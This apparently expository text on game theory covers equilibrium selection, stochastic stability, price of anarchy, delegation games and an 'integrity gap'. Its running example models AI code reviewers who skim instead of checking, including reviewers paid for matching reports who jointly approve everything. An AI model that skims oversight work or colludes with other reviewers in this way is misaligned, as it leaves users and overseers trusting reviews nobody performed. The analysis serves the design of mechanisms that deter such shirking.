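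Harsanyi showed in 1973 that in nearly all games, independent payoff disturbances of this kind don't eliminate any equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson concluded that the choice between correlated and independent uncertainty depends on the context. For two AI reviewers, uncertainty about a shared file's difficulty would be correlated, while uncertainty from separate interruptions would be closer to independent.

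### More than two players

The selection theories based on risk agree when there are two players but can differ widely when there are more. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four of these theories, whose formulas are easy to apply to the ten-reviewer game, where a reviewer who checks gets 4 if all the others check and 0 otherwise. Each theory selects skimming when the payoff from skimming is above some threshold.

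| Theory | Belief about the other nine reviewers | Skimming payoff above which the theory selects skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Güth's deviation stability (1990) | All nine make the same choice | 2 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each chooses independently, and skims more often the more it pays | 0.70 |
| Global games | Any number from 0 to 9 is equally likely to check | 0.40 |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance (1989) | Each independently checks half the time | 0.008 |

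All four theories select skimming when its payoff is 3. If the payoff were 1, only Güth's theory would select checking. The theories differ because they make different assumptions about how strongly a player expects the others' choices to be correlated. Independent reviewers are unlikely to all check at once, so a small payoff from skimming is enough to tempt each of them. Nine copies of one model, given the same input, may well all do the same thing, which is closer to Güth's assumption. That assumption would be less justified for a model trained with varied partners.

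### Populations that make mistakes

Theories of stochastic stability require much less reasoning from the players. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different people play the same game over and over. Each responds as well as possible to an incomplete record of past play, but occasionally makes a mistake. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which more successful strategies spread and random changes never stop. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there in the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become extremely rare.

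Suppose 100 reviewers work in random pairs, and each responds to the last round's mix of strategies. If everyone is checking, about 25 must skim by mistake in the same round before skimming becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone is skimming, about 75 must check by mistake to move the population to checking. When each reviewer errs independently with probability ε, the chances of these two switches are roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵. As ε shrinks, the switch to checking becomes far less likely than the switch to skimming, so the population spends almost all its time skimming. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reports Young's general prediction that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in two-player games with two strategies and two strict equilibria.

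The long run can be extremely long, however. If each reviewer errs 1% of the time, a population that is checking would see 25 or more mistakes in one round about once in 10²⁷ rounds, so in practice it keeps checking. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be much shorter when players interact only with their neighbours. If the 100 reviewers sit in a circle and each works with the two beside it, two adjacent mistakes are enough. Each of the two now has a neighbour who skims, so both keep skimming, the reviewers next to them start skimming too, and the change spreads around the circle.

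The prediction also depends on which mistakes are common. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if error rates can vary between situations, then for each stable outcome of the error-free process, some choice of rates makes it the long-run prediction. For example, if reviewers err with probability ε when everyone skims but only ε⁴ when everyone checks, leaving the checking equilibrium requires an event with probability of order ε¹⁰⁰, and checking becomes the long-run prediction. In practice the bias may go the other way. A reviewer loses 1 by skimming by mistake and 3 by checking by mistake, so reviewers who take more care to avoid larger losses would abandon checking even more easily.

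Which equilibrium is played also depends on how players update their strategies. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that the payoff-dominant equilibrium can prevail if players imitate successful others instead of calculating best responses. Players' attitudes to risk can also affect the outcome. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a game close to the checking game, in which two players get 4 each if both choose the risky action and 3 each if both choose the safe one. If only one chooses the safe action, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. In large populations, sufficiently risk-averse learners settle on the safe action in the long run, and sufficiently risk-seeking learners settle on the risky one.

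This follows from the standard entropic formula, in which a learner values an uncertain payoff u at (1/β) ln E[exp(βu)], where E is the average and a positive β means a taste for risk. In the checking game, a risk-neutral reviewer checks only if its partner checks more than 75% of the time. This threshold falls to about 36% for β = 1 and rises to about 97% for β = −1. Once β exceeds about 0.61, the threshold is below 50%, so checking requires less confidence in the partner than not checking does. A developer who controls how agents respond to variation in reward may therefore be able to influence which equilibrium they reach without changing the rewards themselves.

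### Learning as selection

Stochastic stability describes what happens after many mistakes have moved a population back and forth between equilibria. A training run may stop long before that, so its starting point matters more. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a learning process converges to it.

Under best-response dynamics, players gradually switch to their current best response. In a single large population, everyone ends up checking if more than 75% check at the start, and skimming if fewer do. Skimming's basin of attraction is therefore three times as wide as checking's, which is another way to see that skimming is risk dominant.

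Two separate learners are even less likely to end up checking. Suppose they start with different probabilities of checking and adjust at the same rate. If both start above 3/4, they move towards checking, and if both start below, they move towards skimming. If reviewer A starts above and B below, A checks less because B is unreliable, while B checks more because A is reliable. Whichever crosses 3/4 first determines where both end up. Measured by area, only 1/12 of all starting pairs lead to checking.

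These fractions are probabilities only if every starting point is equally likely, and training runs rarely start at a random point. Two reviewers who already check 80% of the time are in the good basin, even if it is small. Initial training on demonstrations of careful review could put them there, but a first round of rewards that makes one reviewer careless could move both out of it.

No-regret learning covers a wide family of algorithms. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned per round by using the single best fixed strategy throughout:

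maxₜ (1/T) Σₖ [uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢᵏ) − uᵢ(sᵏ)],

where sᵏ is the profile in round k. A no-regret algorithm ensures that this quantity approaches zero or falls below it, whatever the other players do.

If all players use such algorithms, the frequencies with which they play the different profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution μ over strategy profiles such that no player would gain, on average, by committing to a fixed strategy before learning anything about the profile drawn:

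E[uᵢ(s)] ≥ E[uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every strategy tᵢ,

with s drawn from μ. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices under μ can be correlated, for instance because they have all adapted to the same history. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and so is any weighted average of Nash equilibria.

This guarantee does not solve the selection problem in the checking game. Two reviewers have no regret if they always skim or if they always check, because neither would have gained by switching alone. They also have no regret if they both check in half the rounds and both skim in the rest. Each then averages 3.5, whereas always skimming would have earned 3 and always checking 2. Total welfare can therefore be anything from 6 to 8. The guarantee also applies only to average play, so the strategies in use when training stops may not be close to any equilibrium.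 In some games, a smoothness argument still gives a lower bound on the welfare of this average play.

No-regret learners can also be slow to rule out strategies that a reasoning player would reject at once. Wu (2025), in *Towards a Theory of Strategic Alignment*, studied how long they take to eliminate dominated strategies, then those that become dominated once the first are gone, and so on. The standard algorithms can take exponentially long, but Wu's alternative, which gives less weight to old rewards, takes polynomial time when all the players use it. The global-games argument relies on this kind of repeated elimination, so agents that learn only from their rewards may take a long time to behave as it predicts.

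### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

We can solve the checking game by hand, but the work can grow quickly with the number of players and strategies. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. With three or more players, the exact probabilities may be irrational, so the problem is to find a close approximation.

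PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find. In the standard example, an enormous graph consists of paths and loops. We know one end of one path and have to find another end, which must exist, but the path could be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

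Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a stated payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a single construction that covers many such questions, including whether a game has an equilibrium with high total welfare and whether it has more than one equilibrium. They turn a logical formula into a two-player game that always has an equilibrium in which both players choose a default strategy and earn very little. The game has a much better equilibrium only if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. Deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, even though the default equilibrium is trivial to find.

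These results also apply to training runs, which are computations. No training method can reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game unless every PPAD problem has a fast solution. A developer who expects agents to reach equilibrium in a particular game therefore needs a reason specific to that game, as Milionis and colleagues' impossibility theorem also suggests. If training keeps reaching a poor equilibrium of a large game, that is only weak evidence that no better one exists.

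But these results concern worst cases, which a designer can often avoid. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently, and in these games the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute in general. Given the full payoff table, a linear program finds one with the highest welfare. Much of the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium therefore comes from requiring the players to randomize independently. With language models, though, nobody could write out the full payoff table, because each strategy is an entire policy and there are too many to list.

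Hardness also doesn't imply that agents will play badly. The two reviewers in the checking game can find the good equilibrium immediately, but doubt about each other may stop them from playing it. More computing power would not remove that doubt. A designer can reduce it by letting them communicate or by paying less for skimming, or can change the rules so that skimming together is no longer an equilibrium.

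## Ranking equilibria by welfare

Changing the rules takes effort and can have side effects, so a designer should first find out how much a bad equilibrium reduces welfare. The usual way to measure this comes from computer science. In *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009; first version 1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou asked how much performance a network loses when its users act selfishly and without coordination.

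### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Their answer was a ratio, now known as the price of anarchy:

price of anarchy = (highest welfare of any outcome) ÷ (lowest welfare of any Nash equilibrium).

When the payoffs are costs, the ratio is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, so the best possible value is 1. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst equilibrium to measure the loss when nothing steers users towards a good one.

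Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, pointed out that many networks do have something that steers users. A protocol proposes a plan, and each user either accepts it or departs. Since the protocol's designer can propose any equilibrium, the relevant comparison is with the best one:

price of stability = (highest welfare of any outcome) ÷ (highest welfare of any Nash equilibrium).

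In the checking game, the reviewers' total payoff is 8 if both check and 6 in the other two equilibria. The price of anarchy is therefore 8/6 = 4/3, and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1. Neither ratio depends on how likely an equilibrium is. The ten-reviewer version has the same ratios (40/30 and 40/40), although its good equilibrium is much harder to sustain.

The price of anarchy can be much higher than the price of stability. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, k users need the same connection, and each can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. The users of a link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the cheap link, each pays 1/k. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium too. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is k.

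### Pigou's roads and Braess's paradox

A traffic example named after the economist Arthur Pigou has only one equilibrium outcome, and it is inefficient. Two roads lead from one town to another. The first always takes an hour, and the second takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. There are so many drivers that no single driver affects travel times.

The second road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it, and the average journey takes 1 hour. If only a fraction x used it, the average would be

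x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. In the best outcome, half the drivers still take an hour and the other half take only 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off than in equilibrium. But each driver on the slow road would gain by switching, because a driver ignores the delay that it causes to others.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, studied the same behaviour in networks of any shape. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* notes that the price of anarchy in these networks is at most 4/3 if travel times are affine, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Pigou's two roads already reach 4/3, so larger networks with affine travel times are no worse.

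The mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make everyone's journey longer. In his network, drivers can go through town V or town W:

- Through V, the first road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it, and the second takes 1 hour.
- Through W, the first road takes 1 hour and the second takes x hours.

In equilibrium half the drivers go each way, and every journey takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours. This is also the best possible outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1.

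Now suppose a new road from V to W takes no time. A driver can combine the two roads whose times depend on traffic, and this route is never slower than either of the old ones. Everyone therefore uses it, and every journey takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours. If one driver went back to an old route, that journey would also take 2 hours. The best outcome is still the old even split, so the price of anarchy has risen to 4/3.

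Nash's Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way. If the rules allowed only soft play, each player would get 1. Allowing hard play too reduces this to −1. A designer therefore can't assume that giving agents another tool or action is harmless just because they can ignore it.

Conversely, making an option worse can improve the equilibrium. If Braess's new road took an hour, nobody would use it and the average journey would take 1.5 hours again. The paper on improving selfish routing applies this idea more generally, adding delay to some roads to bring the price of anarchy below 4/3. In *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati judge a designer's rules by the resulting price of anarchy.

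### Smoothness: a bound that survives learning

Computing the price of anarchy directly requires knowing every equilibrium, which is rarely possible in a large game. A bound on it is also of limited use if the players never reach an equilibrium. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) addresses both problems by identifying an argument that many existing proofs share.

Write Cᵢ(s) for player i's cost in profile s, and C(s) for the sum of all the players' costs. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two profiles s and s*,

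Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

The left-hand side is the sum of each player's cost when that player alone switches from its strategy in s to its strategy in s*. The condition limits how much the other players' choices can hurt a player who makes this switch.

Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the profile with the lowest total cost. Then

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), by definition

≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because no player gains by switching alone

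≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s), because the game is smooth.

If μ is less than 1, we can subtract μ · C(s) from both sides and divide by 1 − μ:

C(s) ÷ C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

The main application is to congestion games, in which each player chooses a set of resources and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose the cost is ax + b when x players use the resource, where a and b are at least zero and can differ between resources. Let x be the number of users of a resource in s, and x* the number in s*. If a player switches to its strategy in s*, each resource it then uses has at most x + 1 users. Over all the players' switches, each resource comes up x* times, so the left-hand side of the smoothness condition is at most the sum over resources of

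(a(x + 1) + b) · x*.

The rest follows from an inequality that holds for all whole numbers y and z from zero upwards:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Setting y = x* and z = x shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3) ÷ (2/3) = 5/2. This is higher than the 4/3 for road traffic because each player is now large enough to affect the others noticeably.

Some games reach 5/2 exactly. Suppose three agents share six servers, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and the delay at each server equals the number of agents using it. Each agent has two ways to do its job:

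| Agent | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three agents use the short way, nobody shares a server and each agent's delay is 2. If all three use the long way, each A server has two users and each B server has one, so each agent's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent who switched to the short way alone would be the third user of its A server and the second user of its B server, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5. Since switching doesn't reduce an agent's delay, all three using the long way is an equilibrium, with 5/2 times the optimal delay.

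The proof of the bound uses the equilibrium condition only once, to compare each player's cost with the cost of one fixed alternative, s*ᵢ. No-regret learners satisfy the same comparison on average. Let δᵢ(sᵏ) be the amount that player i would have saved in round k by using s*ᵢ instead. The three lines above then give

C(sᵏ) ≤ [λ · C(s*) + Σᵢ δᵢ(sᵏ)] ÷ (1 − μ).

The average of δᵢ over many rounds cannot exceed player i's regret, which a no-regret algorithm brings down to zero or less. The average cost per round is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus a vanishing error. This holds even if the players do not know s* and their strategies never converge. The same argument applies to every coarse correlated equilibrium.

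The bound also weakens gradually if players make small mistakes. For affine congestion games, it rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 when each player's cost is at most 1.1 times what it would be if that player alone switched to any other strategy.

Smoothness does not always give the best bound. In Roughgarden's example, players each choose one of several parallel links with affine costs. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most 4/3, but some mixed equilibria are worse, so no smoothness argument can prove the 4/3 bound.

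Another weakness of the argument is that its bound can be too low, as in the checking game. The version for payoffs guarantees at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best welfare. If s* is the profile in which both reviewers check, the best available constants are λ = 1 and μ = 4/3, which guarantee only 3/7, while the true figure is 3/4. The bound is low because the argument uses only switches to checking, which yield nothing when the partner skims. Using switches to skimming, which always yields 3, gives the exact figure.

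### Good and bad auctions

Researchers have applied the same approach to auctions. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews these results and expresses them as the fraction of the best possible welfare that an auction achieves, which is the reciprocal of the price of anarchy. Welfare here includes the seller's revenue, so payments cancel out and welfare is the total value of the items to the bidders who receive them.

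In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Every pure Nash equilibrium maximizes welfare by giving the item to the bidder who values it most. If a bidder who values the item at 20 won against one who values it at 30, the loser could bid just over 20 and gain nearly 10.

This argument assumes that the loser knows how much it needs to bid. When bidders know only their own values, each has to guess, and one with a high value may bid too low and lose. Hartline reports that every equilibrium in this setting (a Bayes–Nash equilibrium) achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum expected welfare. The guarantee holds for any number of bidders and any distribution of values.

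The guarantee is much worse when bidders want combinations of items. Suppose an auctioneer sells m items, accepts the compatible set of bids with the highest total, and charges winners what they bid. There are m small bidders, who each want a different item, and two large bidders, who each want all m items. Every bidder values what it wants at 1. If both large bidders bid 1 and all the small bidders bid 0, one large bidder wins and welfare is 1. Selling each item to the small bidder who wants it would give a welfare of m.

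This outcome is still an equilibrium. A small bidder acting alone would have to bid at least 1 to win, which would leave it no gain. The small bidders could win together if each bid slightly more than 1/m. Hartline calls the cause an unpriced externality, because the large bidders' competition sets a price that does not reflect how many small bidders the winner shuts out. Every pure equilibrium of this auction achieves at least 1/m of the maximum welfare.

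A less exact rule for choosing winners gives a better welfare guarantee. The auctioneer divides each bid by the square root of the number of items it covers, then accepts bids from the highest score down, skipping any that conflict with one already accepted. A large bidder who bids 1 now has a score of 1/√m. A small bidder can beat this by bidding slightly more than 1/√m and gain almost 1 − 1/√m, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Every pure equilibrium achieves at least 1/√m of the best welfare, and with uncertainty the guarantee is (1 − 1/e)/√m.

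For m = 100 items, the greedy rule raises the guarantee for pure equilibria from 1% to 10%. No auction in which winners pay their bids can improve on 1/√m by more than a constant factor. The original rule always finds the best allocation for the bids it receives, while the greedy rule may not, so a designer who tested both on fixed bids would choose the original rule even though its equilibrium guarantee is worse.

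### Whose payoffs count

Calculating a price of anarchy requires choosing whose payoffs to sum. When AI systems act for people, the two obvious groups are the AI agents and the people they act for, called principals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this by giving each group its own payoffs for the same actions.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway (A) and a beach road (B). The cars' payoffs depend on speed and comfort, while the passengers have their own preferences.

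| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Cars' sum | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Taking the motorway (A) is a dominant strategy for both cars, so both take it. The price of anarchy is 8/6 = 4/3 when measured by the cars' payoffs and 10/5 = 2 when measured by the passengers' payoffs. Even if the cars cooperated to get a total of 8, the passengers' total could be 6 or 10.

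Aligning each car with its own passenger's preferences helps only partly. It removes the bad motorway equilibrium, which was unique, but creates two pure equilibria: (B, A), where the passengers get 10 in total, and (A, B), where they get 6. This leaves a selection problem, because the cars could end up in either one.

In other games, perfect alignment does not prevent a bad equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and responds optimally to the others, the only equilibrium can leave the principals close to their worst possible welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents that faithfully serve their principals both defect, and both principals end up worse off than if the agents had cooperated.

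Sourbut and colleagues derive an upper bound on the principals' loss, with terms for the agents' misalignment with their principals, their individual mistakes and their failure to cooperate. A remaining term depends on how the agents' payoffs are scaled, which their preferences do not determine. Suppose two agents must agree on option X or option Y, and both get 0 if they disagree.

| | Agents' payoffs | Sum | Same payoffs, second player's × 10 | Sum |
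|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 3, 1 | 4 | 3, 10 | 13 |
| Both choose Y | 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 20 | 21 |

Multiplying one player's payoffs by 10 changes none of its choices, so X and Y are equilibria in both versions. But X has the higher total payoff in the first version, and Y has the higher total in the second. If the agents use the first scale but the principals' real stakes follow the second, even perfectly aligned and cooperative agents will choose X, although Y is better for the principals in total. X is still Pareto optimal, since moving to Y would hurt the first principal. A developer who sums several agents' scores therefore also decides how much each principal's interests count.

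The result can also depend on whether welfare is an average or reflects the worst-off user. In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, suppose m agents each send one unit of traffic over one of m identical links, and an agent's delay equals the traffic on its link. In the best arrangement, each agent uses a different link and has a delay of 1. Choosing links uniformly at random is also an equilibrium, in which each agent's expected delay is 2 − 1/m. The expected average delay is therefore less than twice the optimum for any m, but the expected traffic on the busiest link, which is the measure Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used, grows without limit as m increases.

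### Ratios, differences and floors

Adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not affect its choices, but it changes the price of anarchy. The table shows what happens in the checking game when both reviewers' payoffs change in the same way.

| Change to every payoff | Best total | Worst equilibrium total | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Add 100 | 208 | 206 | 1.01 | 2 |
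| Subtract 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 3 | 2 | 0 | Undefined | 2 |
| Multiply by 10 | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 20 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratio is 2 ÷ −2 = −1, which is meaningless. Hartline acknowledges this criticism of ratios but replies that zero has a natural meaning in the cases he studies, such as no sale or no trade. This is a good answer for auctions but less convincing for training rewards, where the zero point is often arbitrary. The difference between the two totals avoids this problem but depends on the unit. Dividing the difference by the full range of totals avoids both problems. In the checking game, totals run from 3 to 8, so the worst equilibrium loses 2/5 of the range.

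The choice of measure can also change which mechanism looks best. In one of Hartline's examples, a seller sets a price, possibly at random, for a buyer whose value is somewhere between 1 and h. The seller does not know how values are distributed and wants protection against the worst case. For h = 100, his formulas give the following results:

| What the seller protects | Lowest expected revenue | Lowest share of the best revenue | Largest shortfall from the best revenue |
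|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum revenue | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| A share of the best revenue | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| A limit on the shortfall | 0 | 0% | 37 |

A seller who wants a guaranteed minimum always charges 1, and so gives up almost all the possible revenue if the buyer would have paid 100. A seller who wants to limit the shortfall never charges less than about 37 and may sell nothing. Hartline prefers the ratio when a mechanism has to work at any scale, because a minimum falls to zero as the stakes shrink and a shortfall grows without limit as they rise. A guaranteed minimum is the more natural choice where a small absolute loss could be catastrophic, but a good price of anarchy does not provide one.

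### Is the worst case too gloomy?

The price of anarchy depends only on the worst equilibrium, which may be unlikely. In the two-link example, that equilibrium requires all k users to choose the expensive link. If just two of them switched together, each of the two would pay 1/2 instead of 1.

The price of stability is more encouraging in games like this. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that when users of a network split the cost of each link equally, the price of stability is at most

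H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

which is only about 5.2 for 100 users. The proof uses a potential function Φ, in which a link with cost c and x users counts as c · H(x). When a user switches to reduce its own cost, Φ falls by the same amount. Since H(x) lies between 1 and H(k) for any link in use, Φ is never below the total cost and never above H(k) times the total cost. Now start with the cheapest possible network and let users switch one at a time whenever this saves them money. They end at an equilibrium N with

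cost(N) ≤ Φ(N) ≤ Φ(cheapest) ≤ H(k) · cost(cheapest).

The bound is exact. Suppose each of k users can either take a private route, which costs user i 1/i, or split the cost of a common route equally with the others who use it. The common route costs slightly more than 1, so the total cost is lowest when everyone shares it. But user k's share is then slightly more than 1/k, so user k switches to the private route. User k − 1 now faces a share slightly above 1/(k − 1) and switches too, and so on until everyone has left. The only equilibrium has every user on a private route, at a total cost of H(k).

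The proof relies on users starting at the optimum, so it is a reason for optimism only if a designer can start them there or propose a good equilibrium to them. Finding a good equilibrium may be hard, since it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has one below a given cost.

In the checking game, the worst-case welfare is close to the expected welfare from a random start. Only 1/12 of starting points lead two separate learners to check, so the expected welfare is 8 × 1/12 + 6 × 11/12 ≈ 6.17, compared with 6 in the worst equilibrium and 8 in the best. Training rarely starts at random, though, so the right measure depends on what the designer knows about the starting point.

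Nehzati's theorem shows that two pure equilibria are unlikely to have the same welfare when strategy sets are open and payoffs have continuous second derivatives. If one of these equilibria has the highest welfare, then typically no other matches it, so which one players reach matters more than it would if all had the same welfare.

The result also holds for weighted sums, as long as the weights are fixed in advance, non-negative and not all zero. A designer can therefore count all players equally or favour some of them, but the best equilibrium may depend on the weights. The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and the difference in welfare could be tiny.

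Symmetry can also preserve ties. If two identical agents have one equilibrium in which the first does the hard work and another in which the second does, both equilibria have the same total welfare. Most small changes to the payoffs would break this tie, but only by making the agents different. Copies of one model that receive the same rewards may therefore be an exception to the general rule.

### Bounding welfare in a market with an AI buyer

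An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest welfare over a whole set of equilibria instead of picking one. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) does this for a simulated market with an AI buyer, using correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile from a known probability distribution and privately recommends to each player its own part, and no player can gain by departing from its recommendation. The set of correlated equilibria includes every Nash equilibrium, and a linear program can find the lowest and highest welfare in it, as it can for coarse correlated equilibria.

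In Ning's market, two sellers each choose one of three markups and one of three ways to describe their fees, which makes 81 combinations. The buyer, a small language model from 2025 called Qwen3-8B, can choose either offer or neither. Ning compared two ways of helping it. In the calculator version, the model writes the arithmetic for each offer's total price, and ordinary software computes the totals and picks the better option. In the disclosure version, the model receives the correct totals but makes the choice itself.

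| | Calculator | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that chose a best option | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| Lowest consumer surplus in any correlated equilibrium | 32.92 | 53.06 |

Consumer surplus is the value of the service to the buyer minus its price and a small charge for computation. The calculator did better than disclosure on accuracy, and also on average surplus when Ning weighted all 81 combinations equally. But sellers would not choose all the combinations equally often, because their incentives depend on which offers the buyer gets wrong and how profitable those mistakes are. In the worst equilibrium, the buyer did better with disclosure.

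The size of a mistake matters as well as its frequency. Ning gives a hypothetical example with options worth 100, 99 and 0. A buyer that picks the best option 90% of the time and otherwise gets 0 averages 90, while one that picks it 80% of the time and otherwise gets 99 averages 99.8.

The evidence for the reversal is mixed. Ning also chose the sellers' behaviour using 32 of the 48 scenarios and tested it on the other 16, where disclosure was ahead by 25.51 units (95% interval 10.69 to 42.08). But the sellers could have gained by changing their behaviour in those 16 scenarios, so it was no longer an equilibrium. When Ning resampled the scenarios and solved for the equilibria again each time, the difference ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, which includes zero. The comparison also leaves out the cost of verifying the totals, which would cancel disclosure's advantage in the table if consumers paid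 about 20 units per decision.

These figures count only the buyer's welfare. A lower markup helps the buyer and costs the seller the same amount, so consumer surplus can rise without changing total surplus. The sellers did not need to lie to do well. Every description in the market stated the fees accurately, including the descriptions that made fees hard to compare.

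## Ranking equilibria by honesty and compliance: the integrity gap

The sellers in Ning's market described their fees accurately, yet some equilibria were still bad for the buyer. An equilibrium can also be good for its players even if none of them follows the rules. A designer who cares about honesty therefore has to measure it separately from welfare.

The integrity gap is the distance between the conduct a mechanism prescribes and the conduct at a given equilibrium. The name is not standard in game theory. The nearest established idea is agency loss, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes as a gap between the outcome a principal intends and how the system behaves. The integrity gap measures only conduct, so it can be large even when the principal gets the intended outcome.

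Suppose a mechanism asks player i for conduct hᵢ, and dᵢ measures how far a strategy is from that conduct, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for none. With n players,

integrity gap at s = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ(sᵢ, hᵢ).

In the checking game, the rules ask both reviewers to check, and dᵢ can be the share of its work that reviewer i skims.

| Equilibrium | Integrity gap | Reviewers' total payoff |
|---|---|---|
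| Both check | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed (each checks with probability 3/4) | 1/4 | 6 |
| Both skim | 1 | 6 |

The reviewers have the same welfare in the last two equilibria, but they skim a quarter of their work in one and all of it in the other.

Adding a constant to every payoff changes the price of anarchy but not the integrity gap, which depends only on the strategies and the chosen measure, whether dᵢ or another. If one careful reviewer is enough to catch a fault, a designer might prefer to measure the share of changes that nobody checks, which is 0, 1/16 and 1 at the three equilibria. If every change needs two careful reviewers, the share that falls short is 0, 7/16 and 1, so the mixed equilibrium looks poor by this measure though nearly perfect by the previous one.

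A designer who cannot influence which equilibrium the players reach should look at the largest integrity gap across all the equilibria. In the checking game, that gap is 1. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model fraud with similar caution in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. A principal commits to an audit policy, and the agents then choose the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

Researchers can also measure conduct when they cannot calculate the equilibria. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave language-model agents government roles in simulations and scored their rule-breaking against a rubric. These scores describe what the agents did, but not whether any agent could have gained by acting differently.

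### When welfare and integrity disagree

Now suppose each reviewer gets 5 instead of 3 when both skim. Paying reviewers for matching reports could have this effect, since two reviewers who approve everything always agree. A reviewer who skims alone still gets 3, and one who checks alone still gets 0. It is still an equilibrium for both to check, and another for both to skim. In the mixed equilibrium, each reviewer checks with probability p, where 4p = 3p + 5(1 − p), so p = 5/6.

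The table adds the users who rely on the review. They lose 6 if nobody checks and nothing otherwise.

| Equilibrium | Integrity gap | Reviewers' total | Users | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed | 1/6 | 6.67 | −0.17 | 6.5 |
| Both skim | 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

The reviewers' welfare is highest when both skim, which is the worst equilibrium for integrity. When total welfare includes the users, the three equilibria rank in the same order as they do by integrity. This depends on how much the users lose. If they lost less than 2, joint skimming would still have the highest total. If they lost between 2 and about 3.4, joint checking would have the highest total, but joint skimming would still rank above the mixed equilibrium.

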